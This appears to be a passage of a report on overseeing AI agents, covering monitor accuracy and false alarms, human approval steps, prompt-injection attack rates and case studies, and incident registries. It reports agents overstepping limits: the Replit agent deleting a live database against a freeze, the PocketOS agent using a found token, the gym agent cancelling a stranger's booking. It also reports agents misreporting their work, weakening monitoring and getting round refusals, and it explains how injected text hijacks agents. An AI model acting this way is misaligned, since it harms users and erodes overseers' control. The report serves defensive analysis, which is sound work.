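| Ji and colleagues | 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% | Not given |
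| Ji and colleagues | The 160 of those actions that the check examined | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, August version | Invented attacks inserted into real coding work | 7% | Not given |

Only the first two rows come from ordinary use, and the second covers just 52 actions, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to the different workload. Their tasks were unusually hard, but real users do give vague instructions, so a company should not assume that 17% applies to its own agents.

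The fast first stage, used alone, wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 harmful ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This favours the automated check, but a model did the grading, and part of the difference may come from who uses which mode, since users chose their own.

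OpenAI has published less about errors. It reports that Auto-review approves around 99% of the actions it examines, and that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. An approval rate doesn't show how accurate a reviewer is, whether human or automated. OpenAI used partly synthetic tests to measure how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses, because its internal traffic contains too few of them.

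OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents after they have acted. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It raised none at the highest level. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but that comparison leaves out incidents that both the monitor and employees missed. Treating agents as adversaries also means planning for them to interfere with the monitor, and OpenAI said in October that some of its agents had weakened its monitoring.

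### Two harmful actions among 20,000

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 20,000 actions a day, of which 2 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On an average day it raises

0.9 × 2 = 1.8 true alarms and 0.01 × 19,998 ≈ 200 false ones.

The share of alarms that are real is 1.8 / 201.8, or about 0.9%. More generally, if *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of those the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

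*dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

When the share of harmful actions, *h*, is tiny, the false-alarm rate, *f*, matters far more than the catch rate, *d*. Catching every harmful action would raise the number of true alarms only from 1.8 to 2. With Anthropic's published rates of 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses, the company would get about 80 false alarms and 1.7 true ones, so 2% of the alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, a monitor that caught 90% of harmful actions would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 11,000.

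At two minutes each, the original 202 alarms a day would take a person nearly seven hours to review, and the reviewer would learn that about 111 of every 112 are false. A reviewer who treated alarms as Anthropic's testers treated prompts would stop 13.6% of the actions behind the 1.8 true alarms a day. That is about one harmful action every four days, out of the eight that agents would take in that time. Real reviewers should do better, because an alarm marks an action as suspicious and a routine prompt doesn't.

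Human supervision may still come too late. In a Trellix survey reported by Pogorelec, an insider incident took 15 hours to handle, about seven to detect and eight to respond to. These are a vendor's survey estimates, and most of the incidents involved people rather than AI. If detection took as long for these agents, they would take nearly 6,000 more actions before anyone noticed the first harmful one. In that case, a monitor whose alarms wait for a person to respond would be closer to after-the-fact review than to live monitoring.

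False alarms are much less of a burden when they go back to the agent, as they do in auto mode. Eighty false alarms then lead to 80 second attempts and perhaps take no staff time. But sending alarms back works only if the agent accepts refusals in good faith. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on in a different way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Returning alarms to the agent therefore suits the employee model better than the adversary model. The first version of auto mode also used one Claude model to check another, so the two might share blind spots.

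Another remedy is to send fewer harmless actions to the monitor. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises companies to adjust the sandbox to cover routine safe work, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve many routine requests. Suppose the sandbox makes 19,000 of the company's daily actions safe enough to need no check, and both harmful actions are among the remaining 1,000. With the same accuracy as before, the monitor now raises about 10 false alarms a day alongside its 1.8 true ones. About 15% of its alarms are then real, and a person can give all 12 or so proper attention.

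### Approval steps and enforced limits

The Frontier Model Forum worries that some approval steps, which users may ignore or click through, create only "the illusion of oversight". It adds that reviewing every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel. Yan's results give some support to the worry about illusion, because participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, including the group that let the most overreach through. A company that felt similarly in control might give an agent access it would otherwise have withheld, and would then be worse off than with no approval step.

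An approval step stops an agent from acting until a person approves, but it doesn't ensure that the person judges the request carefully. If a payment service requires a click from an authorised person, for example, the agent cannot pay without that click, but the person may click without reading the request. An automated check that can block actions has the same weakness, because the model that decides when to block can make mistakes, even if the agent cannot get around a block.

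OpenAI's rule is therefore that an advisory check should never be the only protection. The monitor in the example misses 10% of harmful actions, which at two harmful actions a day comes to 73 misses a year. If all of them are payments and the payment service refuses anything above $500, the company can lose at most $36,500 a year. Without the cap, a single missed payment could cost more than that. The monitor is still worth having because it prevents most of the losses that the cap would allow.

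Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and so has a commercial interest in this position, but the evidence on prompts mostly supports it. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The 13.6% refusal rate is weak evidence against that advice, because the testers were responding to one prompt among dozens. Carefully reviewing a few important actions is a different task, and none of these studies measured how well people do it.

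Even if people approve only irreversible actions, they may have many to review. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents take 20,000 actions a day would have 160 to approve, so it might require approval only for irreversible actions above a certain value.

The design of the approval step also matters. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers an action's proposed effect, the resource it would affect and its destination. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's agent platform lets a company hand an action to a person who can change its details before it runs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing people who do not benefit from the output they approve. A company can also test its reviewers,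 as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a dangerous request that cannot run. If reviewers approve most of these requests, the company should stop counting the approval step as a protection.

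## Agents hijacked by the content they read

A reviewer who refuses an agent's dangerous request stops only that action. If planted text caused the request, the text is still in the agent's input, and the agent may try the same thing another way. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, results from how language models process text, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly than most other ways agents fail.

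### Instructions and data in one stream

When the customer-case agent handles a late refund, its harness joins the company's standing instructions, the support worker's request and the customer's complaint into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model chooses what to write next based on the whole sequence. Nothing in that computation prevents the model from following a sentence in the complaint as an instruction.

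Developers train models to prioritise text from the developer and the user over anything that tools return. This usually works, but it is a learned tendency that unusual wording can overcome. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past such defences.

Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, the visitor can type in a command of their own. Prepared statements fix this. The program first sends the database a command with gaps, which fixes what the command does, and the database then treats anything that fills a gap only as a value.

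In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in a blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that the resemblance between the two attacks leads people to expect a similar fix. Databases always had a way to separate commands from values, and programmers only had to use it properly. Language models have no such feature. The centre therefore advises companies to make attacks harder, limit what a successful one can do, and consider not using a language model where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

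Perfect separation would also make agents less useful, since they often need to follow instructions in what they read. A coding agent follows a manual to use a service, and an office assistant carries out tasks listed in an email. The agent has to decide which of these instructions to obey. Web browsers face a related problem when pages load code from elsewhere, and they manage it by limiting where the code may come from and what it can access. The website's owner chooses those sources, but a user who asks an agent to "sort out this complaint" hasn't chosen which sources it may take instructions from.

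Separating instructions from data also would not protect an agent from false information. A complaint that quotes another customer's order number may lead the agent to open the wrong record, even though the complaint contains no instruction.

### A deputy with two masters

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

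The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the customer did not. The compiler was using both its own authority and the customer's, and had no way to tell the operating system which one it meant to use. Hardy's remedy was to have customers pass the permission along with the file name, so that the compiler could write their output only to files they could write to themselves.

An AI agent is a confused deputy, but it is harder to fix than the compiler in the original example, which programmers could repair. The National Cyber Security Centre calls language models "inherently confusable".

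The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the pattern with the procurement agent whose fraudulent payments looked legitimate in the logs. To reduce friction, the organisation had given the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and had reviewed those permissions only when it deployed the agent. Other agents came to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker who gained control of one minor tool could then use all of the procurement agent's access.

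The organisation had presumably rated that tool low-risk based on what the tool itself could do. But an agent that could approve payments read its output, so anyone assessing a tool also needs to check which agents read from it.

Hardy's remedy is less effective against prompt injection than against a dishonest user. The rule *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *T* limits an agent to the permissions shared by the agent (*A*), its user (*U*) and its task (*T*), which stops a dishonest user from borrowing the agent's permissions. But when an attacker plants text in a complaint, the agent reads it while working for an honest support worker. The system therefore uses the support worker's permissions as *U*, and the check against *U* passes. Only *T* still protects the company, and only if someone defined it narrowly.

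### 271,588 attempts on 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's AI testing centre CAISI and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents with text planted in material the agents were about to read.

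The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with business or household tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

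After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. Some attempts succeeded against every model. The success rate was 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 4.8% against Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores on a test of scientific knowledge hardly predicted these rates. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same score but different success rates, so the developer's training seems to matter more than general ability.

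Sponsors of the competition made several of the models, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, which guards against the most obvious bias.

The rates in some ways overstate the risk in ordinary use. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the figures as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

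The success rates are also too low because they leave out most of the attacks that worked but were visible to the user. If an agent sends a company's money to a fraudster, the company loses the money even if the agent mentions the payment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the concealment test. The most resistant models took it in between 1% and 3% of attempts.

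A rate per attempt also differs from the chance that a determined attacker eventually succeeds. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or roughly 324 for each if they were evenly spread. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in a given scenario would be

1 − 0.995³²⁴ ≈ 80%,

and attackers would have beaten the model in about 30 scenarios. They beat it in 13. Its weaknesses were concentrated in certain tasks, so a company using that model might be almost safe or badly exposed, depending on what its agent did. The average says little about which.

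Dziemian and colleagues then retried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who finds a text that works on a strong model therefore has a good chance of reusing it widely, including on agents from other suppliers.

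### Attack rates on newer models

Gray Swan now repeats the competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds up to August 2026. The models in the original competition are well behind today's. System cards, which are developers' own safety documents, show large improvements since then, but they also show that results depend heavily on the test.

In February, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for how often attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded. The rate varied more between working environments than it does between many models. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the agent operated a system through its screen, the rate was far higher and kept rising with repeated attempts. Figures for later models appear in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection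 Defense* (Cross, 2026).

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-based work, no extra safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same work with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
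| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | None | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of attacks in outside content | 2.87% | Cross |

The rows measure different things, so Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% do not show which model is safer. OpenAI's figures show that attacks on GPT-6 Sol through outside content succeeded nearly 300 times as often as attacks typed directly to the model, which succeeded only 0.01% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the same pattern in an earlier model. A company that looks only at the figure for direct attacks could badly underestimate the risk to an agent that reads other people's documents.

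Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which is impressive but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. *FrontierBreach*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, reports that the company's attacks succeeded on leading models from every provider, though PromptArmor benefits from such findings.

Suppose the 2.87% success rate applied to a customer-case agent that handles 2,000 complaints a day, two of which contain a competent attack. An attack would succeed about once every 17 days. For any real company, both the success rate and the number of attacks are guesses. The number of attacks matters as much as the success rate, but buyers can't find it in a system card.

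Attackers are improving too. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models scored too well on the commonly used tests for the results to reveal much. OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models so that it could find and fix weaknesses before release. Outsiders can also automate the search for weaknesses. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was a better attacker than weaker models, partly because it took up promising strategies sooner and reworded its texts to arouse less suspicion. Agents that last year's attackers rarely hijacked may therefore be hijacked more often by newer ones.

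An agent can resist an attack and still do its job badly. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 mostly smaller or older models, attackers took control in 19.6% of runs on average, but in only 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the same share for GPT-5 Nano. Under attack, however, the quality score for Haiku's ordinary work fell from 75.0% to 52.6%, while GPT-5 Nano's fell only from 65.0% to 63.3%. A drop like Haiku's could be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a company's support desk.

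The type of attack also matters. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested agents that draft compliance documents from suppliers' material. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average, but four of the five types each succeeded 5% of the time or less. Most of the successes must have come from the fifth type, falsification, which also succeeded in every trial against the older GPT-4o. A false entry in a compliance document is harder for other software to catch than an attempt to send the document to a stranger.

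### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against many commercial products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven such attacks and identifies the security principles each one violated. The violations marked in its summary table sometimes differ from those described in the text.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks marked in the table | Attacks according to the text |
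|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data does not reach untrusted places | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | Every request passes through a check | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent cannot alter the parts that enforce the rules | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | Protection survives a person's mistake | 2 | 1 |

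The text and the table disagree about an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, in which planted content got into the memory and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker as well. The text lists this as a violation of least privilege, since the app could contact any server whether or not the user's request called for it, but the table doesn't mark that violation. The text seems right. It also lists two more principles than the table for an attack on the code editor Cursor, and one fewer for an attack on OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator. These differences don't change the order of the top three.

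In several cases the company had built a protection but left a gap in it. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to an unknown destination, but exempted one that could also send data out. The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings, so planted text led it to approve commands that were supposed to require its user's approval. Microsoft 365 Copilot hid private information in a link, which sent the data out only when the user clicked it. Operator copied personal details from a site where its user was logged in and pasted them into the attacker's page.

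All eleven attacks broke the rule on information flow, which is the hardest to enforce on a language model. Least privilege is much easier to apply and would have helped in six or seven cases. For example, planted text could not have led the coding agent Devin to expose its whole file system if Devin had been able to put online only what its tests needed.

Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, which the paper also lists as an author affiliation. The sample shows how a skilled person gets into these products, but it can't show how often criminals do or which principle companies in general neglect most.

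### Removing one of three abilities

If a company can't prevent an agent from being misled, it can try to ensure that a misled agent has no private data to steal or no way to send it out. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. The proposed remedy is to remove one of the three.

For its example of a hijacked email agent, the Frontier Model Forum suggests letting the agent read only emails from trusted senders, access only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Each restriction makes the agent less useful. An agent that ignores strangers misses new customers, one that sees only part of the inbox gives incomplete answers, and one with a fixed list of recipients cannot reply to anybody new.

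The customer-case agent needs all three abilities to do its whole job. It gets its task from the complaint and the facts from the customer's record, so the company can most easily remove external communication. The agent can draft a reply for a support worker to send. This keeps most of the time savings, but the last check for leaked data then depends on a tired worker.

Blocking every route by which data can leave is also difficult. Copilot needed no permission to send data, because the user's click sent it. Some developers now stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already in a public index, which blocks addresses that an attacker has made up to carry data.

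In October 2025, Meta published the "Agents Rule of Two", a broader version of the lethal trifecta, which concerns only data theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does. Because the third property includes changes, the rule also covers an agent that deletes a customer's records without communicating externally.

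Meta's own examples illustrate the tradeoffs. A travel assistant may read the web and have access to its user's details, but must ask before it books or pays. A research assistant may browse anywhere and fill in forms, but works in a browser without the user's logins, so it cannot read a newspaper the user subscribes to. An internal coding agent may change important systems, but can read only material from trusted authors, which rules out most public bug reports.

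An agent can hold one pair of properties in one session and a different pair in the next, because each new session starts with an empty input. This separation fails if planted text can get into the agent's memory, as the attack on ChatGPT showed. A single pair can also be harmful. If an agent reads the open web and can post in public, a stranger might get it to publish something defamatory under the company's name, even though it has no secrets to leak.

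The rule's weakest part is its exception for agents with human approval. Useful office work tends to need all three properties, so a company that follows the rule will often rely on that approval, yet only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The rule is better used to identify agents that need tight limits on payments, recipients and records than to justify adding an approval step.

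### Deceived employees and hijacked agents

According to *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026), OpenAI now views prompt injection much like social engineering, in which fraudsters use tricks and false pretexts to get people, including employees, to hand over money or information.

Companies defend against social engineering partly by training their staff, but they have only a weak equivalent for agents. A deployer can add a warning to the agent's instructions, but attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark still succeeded 14.1% of the time when the agent was reminded of the user's request. The developer can do far more by training the model, as the fall in attack success from 5.5% to 2.0% between two versions of Claude suggests, but the deployer has to wait for that training. A clerk who has nearly paid a false invoice remembers it and warns colleagues, whereas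 an agent starts its next case with no memory of the attempt unless somebody has arranged for one. A fraudster also gets only a few chances to deceive a particular clerk, while an attacker can practise on a rented copy of the model for weeks before sending anything to the company.

The employee model is more useful here for its routine precautions than for its trust in the employee's judgement. Sensible firms do not expect training to stop every fraud, so they also require a second signature on large payments and confirm a supplier's new bank details by telephone. The equivalent for an agent is a limit enforced outside the AI model, which is the tool model's main recommendation. If the refund service rejects anything above $50, a complaint that deceives the agent costs the company at most $50. Such a limit does not stop the agent from relying on a false statement in a document it is allowed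 to read, so the company also needs to check important documents against the original source.

The adversary model calls for many of the same limits, and for monitoring that would detect an agent opening forty records for one complaint. But it can lead a company to blame the agent, when the hostile party is whoever wrote the text and the agent may have been trying to help throughout. A company that treated the agent as disloyal might replace its model and leave the text in the shared mailbox, where the new model would read it too. The competition results suggest that a text that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 would have a 44% to 81% chance of working on any of the other models tested.

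## Agents that overreach or make mistakes while doing their task

Agents also do harm when nobody has planted instructions for them to read. Between July 2025 and August 2026, agents working for their own users deleted the live databases of two small companies and took a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list. The best accounts come from the users, so they are detailed but one-sided.

### A deleted database during a code freeze

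In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which makes software from users' descriptions. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database. Lemkin had told it to stop all changes and to show him any proposed change first (SFist, 2025). According to SaaStr, he had warned it eleven times in capital letters.

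The agent could reach the live data because Replit then used a single database for both testing and real use, which Lemkin had not realised. By SaaStr's account, some database queries came back empty and the agent responded by running destructive commands. It deleted 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands and said it had "panicked", according to Fortune (2025). It also falsely said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. Lemkin eventually got the data back.

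SaaStr classifies the false claim as deception and hallucination. Hallucination seems more likely, because the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and may have been guessing. Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to cover up the deletion, which is harder to explain as a guess. Either way, he nearly gave up on data he could have restored.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent restricted to the development database by default. Replit now documents this separation for published apps. A new planning mode lets users discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr complains that this still does not give users a freeze the agent cannot break.

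The agent made the changes despite an explicit instruction not to, so this incident is close to knowing rule-breaking. Its confession does little to settle whether it knew, because a model asked why it broke a rule will usually write a plausible explanation, whether or not that explanation describes what led to the act.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, lost its database on 24 April 2026. Crane was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

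The agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It had no key for that, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted his data. But Railway's tokens could not be limited to one kind of operation, so this one could delete volumes too. With a single request that took nine seconds, the agent deleted the live data and the volume's backups, which Railway stored on the same volume.

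Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, and concluded that it had violated every principle it was given. That verdict is harsher than the quoted rule supports, since deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is better read as a summary of events written for a user who had just lost his data and wanted an explanation.

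For more than 30 hours, Railway could not say whether it could recover any of the data. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as their customers arrived to collect cars. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote. He had left the token where the agent could find it, though he says he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out at once. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that automated scripts had relied on immediate deletion. Railway (2026) has since applied the same delay to API requests, and cites "an overeager agent" as a reason.

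### A stranger's place on the waiting list

In August 2026, an Australian who gave only the name Andrew told ABC News about his assistant, which ran on OpenClaw, a harness for personal agents, reportedly with a Claude model. Information Age retells the story. Andrew asked the agent to book his morning gym classes, and it bypassed the booking limit to reserve places months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list.

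The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that it could do this because the gym's software had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation. The agent openly told Andrew that it had "tested this" on the person in first place and that his own position had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to reverse the cancellation, it replied: "Bad news – I can't add them back".

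The story deserves some caution, because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products and the public account depends on him. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the case the day after ABC's report, but the notice relies on that report and so is not independent confirmation.

The notice calls this specification gaming, which means achieving a stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with its purpose. In the agencies' example, an agent disables security updates to maximise uptime. Suppose a server needs one ten-minute reboot a month to install updates, which limits it to 99.977% uptime in a 30-day month. The agent can raise this to 100% by disabling updates, but the server then becomes steadily easier to attack, which the uptime score doesn't measure.

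The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to build in security constraints alongside performance goals and to test for loopholes. Here, the company could stop counting planned maintenance as downtime, so that the agent gains nothing by skipping updates. The agent might then record every crash as planned maintenance, so the company would have to look for new loopholes after each correction.

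Andrew could move up the waiting list only if someone ahead of him left it, so his request invited the shortcut of removing someone. A human assistant would have understood that he wanted them to ask the gym or watch for cancellations. However, the agent described the removal as a test, so it may have been a careless experiment that happened to work.

Specification gaming is a poor explanation for the two database deletions. The PocketOS agent was wrong about what the volume contained, and a more precise goal would not have corrected that. In the other case, Lemkin's instruction to change nothing could hardly have been more precise.

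### How many reported failures had no attacker

Nobody knows how often deployed agents fail, because there is no count of all the tasks they attempt. Collections of reported incidents give some idea of the causes. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They merged 602 candidates into 487 records and noted whether each involved an attacker and whether anyone suffered real harm. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action:

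| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 56 | 44 |
| A failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| A vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 164 | 2 |
| A demonstration by researchers | 78 | 1 |

Failures with no attacker make up only 11% of these records but 42% of those with real harm. Counting every disclosure therefore makes accidents look like a much smaller part of the problem than counting only the harmful cases does.

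Neither percentage measures how common accidents are. Security researchers build a reputation by publishing vulnerabilities, and a single research site supplied 75 of the 336 records. A company gains little by announcing that its own agent deleted its data. The Replit, PocketOS and gym incidents became known because users chose to talk about them. The records therefore probably omit many accidents, though victims conceal attacks too. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so their agreement is less informative.

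The registry also shows a gap in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection cases, all of which involve an attacker. A company that chose an agent for its excellent score on such a test would still not know whether the agent deletes databases based on a guess.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public databases by what went wrong between the agent and the people involved, sometimes giving an incident several labels. The most common label, applied to 261 incidents, is "boundary violation", in which the agent reaches further or does more than the user asked. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

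Wang and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot, and some of the incidents they studied involved attackers. They compared 242 incidents in which the system led the work with 453 in which a person took part at each step. Boundary violations appear in 38% of each group. But somebody could see the failure and had no real chance to stop it in 22% of the system-led incidents, compared with only 1% of the others.

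These shares describe what the databases contain, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences between them. The databases rely heavily on media reports, which favour dramatic cases. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed around 230 in all. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if autonomy mainly affects how much time people have to react.

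A company cannot use the harm rates in Kumar and colleagues' registry to decide how much autonomy is safe. Records of fully autonomous systems involve real harm 54% of the time, compared with 8% for assistants, but this gap does not show that autonomy makes harm more likely. Most of the assistant records are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm at any level of autonomy. Among the accidents alone, all four records of assistants involved harm, as did 13 of the 16 records of fully autonomous systems.

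### Permissions, questions and suspicion

The three trust models would each have tried to prevent the incidents in a different way.

| Incident | A permission not granted | A question first | Suspicion of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would have prevented it: the agent works only on a test database | Would probably have prevented it, but the agent ignored an instruction to ask | Would have led Lemkin to try recovery despite the agent's claim |
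| PocketOS | Would have prevented it: the token works only for domains | Would probably have prevented it, but the agent did not ask | Could have prevented it by blocking use of a key from outside the task |
| Gym booking | Would have prevented it, but only the gym's software supplier could impose it | Would have prevented it if Andrew had objected to removing a stranger | Could have prevented it by blocking changes to other people's bookings |

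Withholding a permission is the most dependable remedy, but deployers could not always do this selectively. Railway offered no narrower token, so Crane could only have kept the token away from the agent. Andrew could not add a check to his gym's software. The Australian Signals Directorate advises businesses with online services to expect agents to find such flaws "at speed and scale". Part of the work therefore falls to companies that never chose to use an agent.

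An agent's access can also widen when it inherits a person's permissions. Wang and colleagues, relying on press reports, describe an incident at Amazon in December 2025. The company's coding agent, Kiro, inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Because the engineer's own permissions were broad, only limiting the agent's access according to its task would have helped.

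Asking the user would have been more useful in these incidents than the poor record of approval prompts suggests, because a question like "May I cancel this stranger's booking?" takes no technical knowledge to answer, unlike a request to approve a raw command. But it is hard to get an agent to recognise that it should ask. When questioned afterwards, the PocketOS agent wrote that it should have asked Crane first, but it had not applied that principle while working.

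Suspicion is mostly useful for checking the agent's account of events. A deployer who didn't trust the claim that nothing could be restored would have tried Replit's rollback anyway. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person to respond to an alert about the token, so a monitor would have had to block the request automatically. The gym case involved no concealment to detect.

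Another precaution is to make actions reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't require anyone to predict why an agent might delete something, and it causes little inconvenience when the deletion is legitimate. But it covers only deletions made through Railway. In another incident in Wang and colleagues' collection, Google's Antigravity agent tried to clear one project's cache but erased an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the data largely failed. A delay on the user's own machine would not have restored the gym member's place either, because that record belonged to someone else.

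### What a supervisor can do about it

The employee model describes these failures well. Managers know how to handle new recruits who guess instead of checking, skip the documentation and are too eager to finish. They give clearer instructions, supervise them more closely, reprimand them after mistakes and withhold promotion.

According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin repeated his instructions and had the agent write an apology email, which he considered partly untruthful. The apology could not affect the agent's next session unless somebody stored it, and even then it would just be one more instruction.

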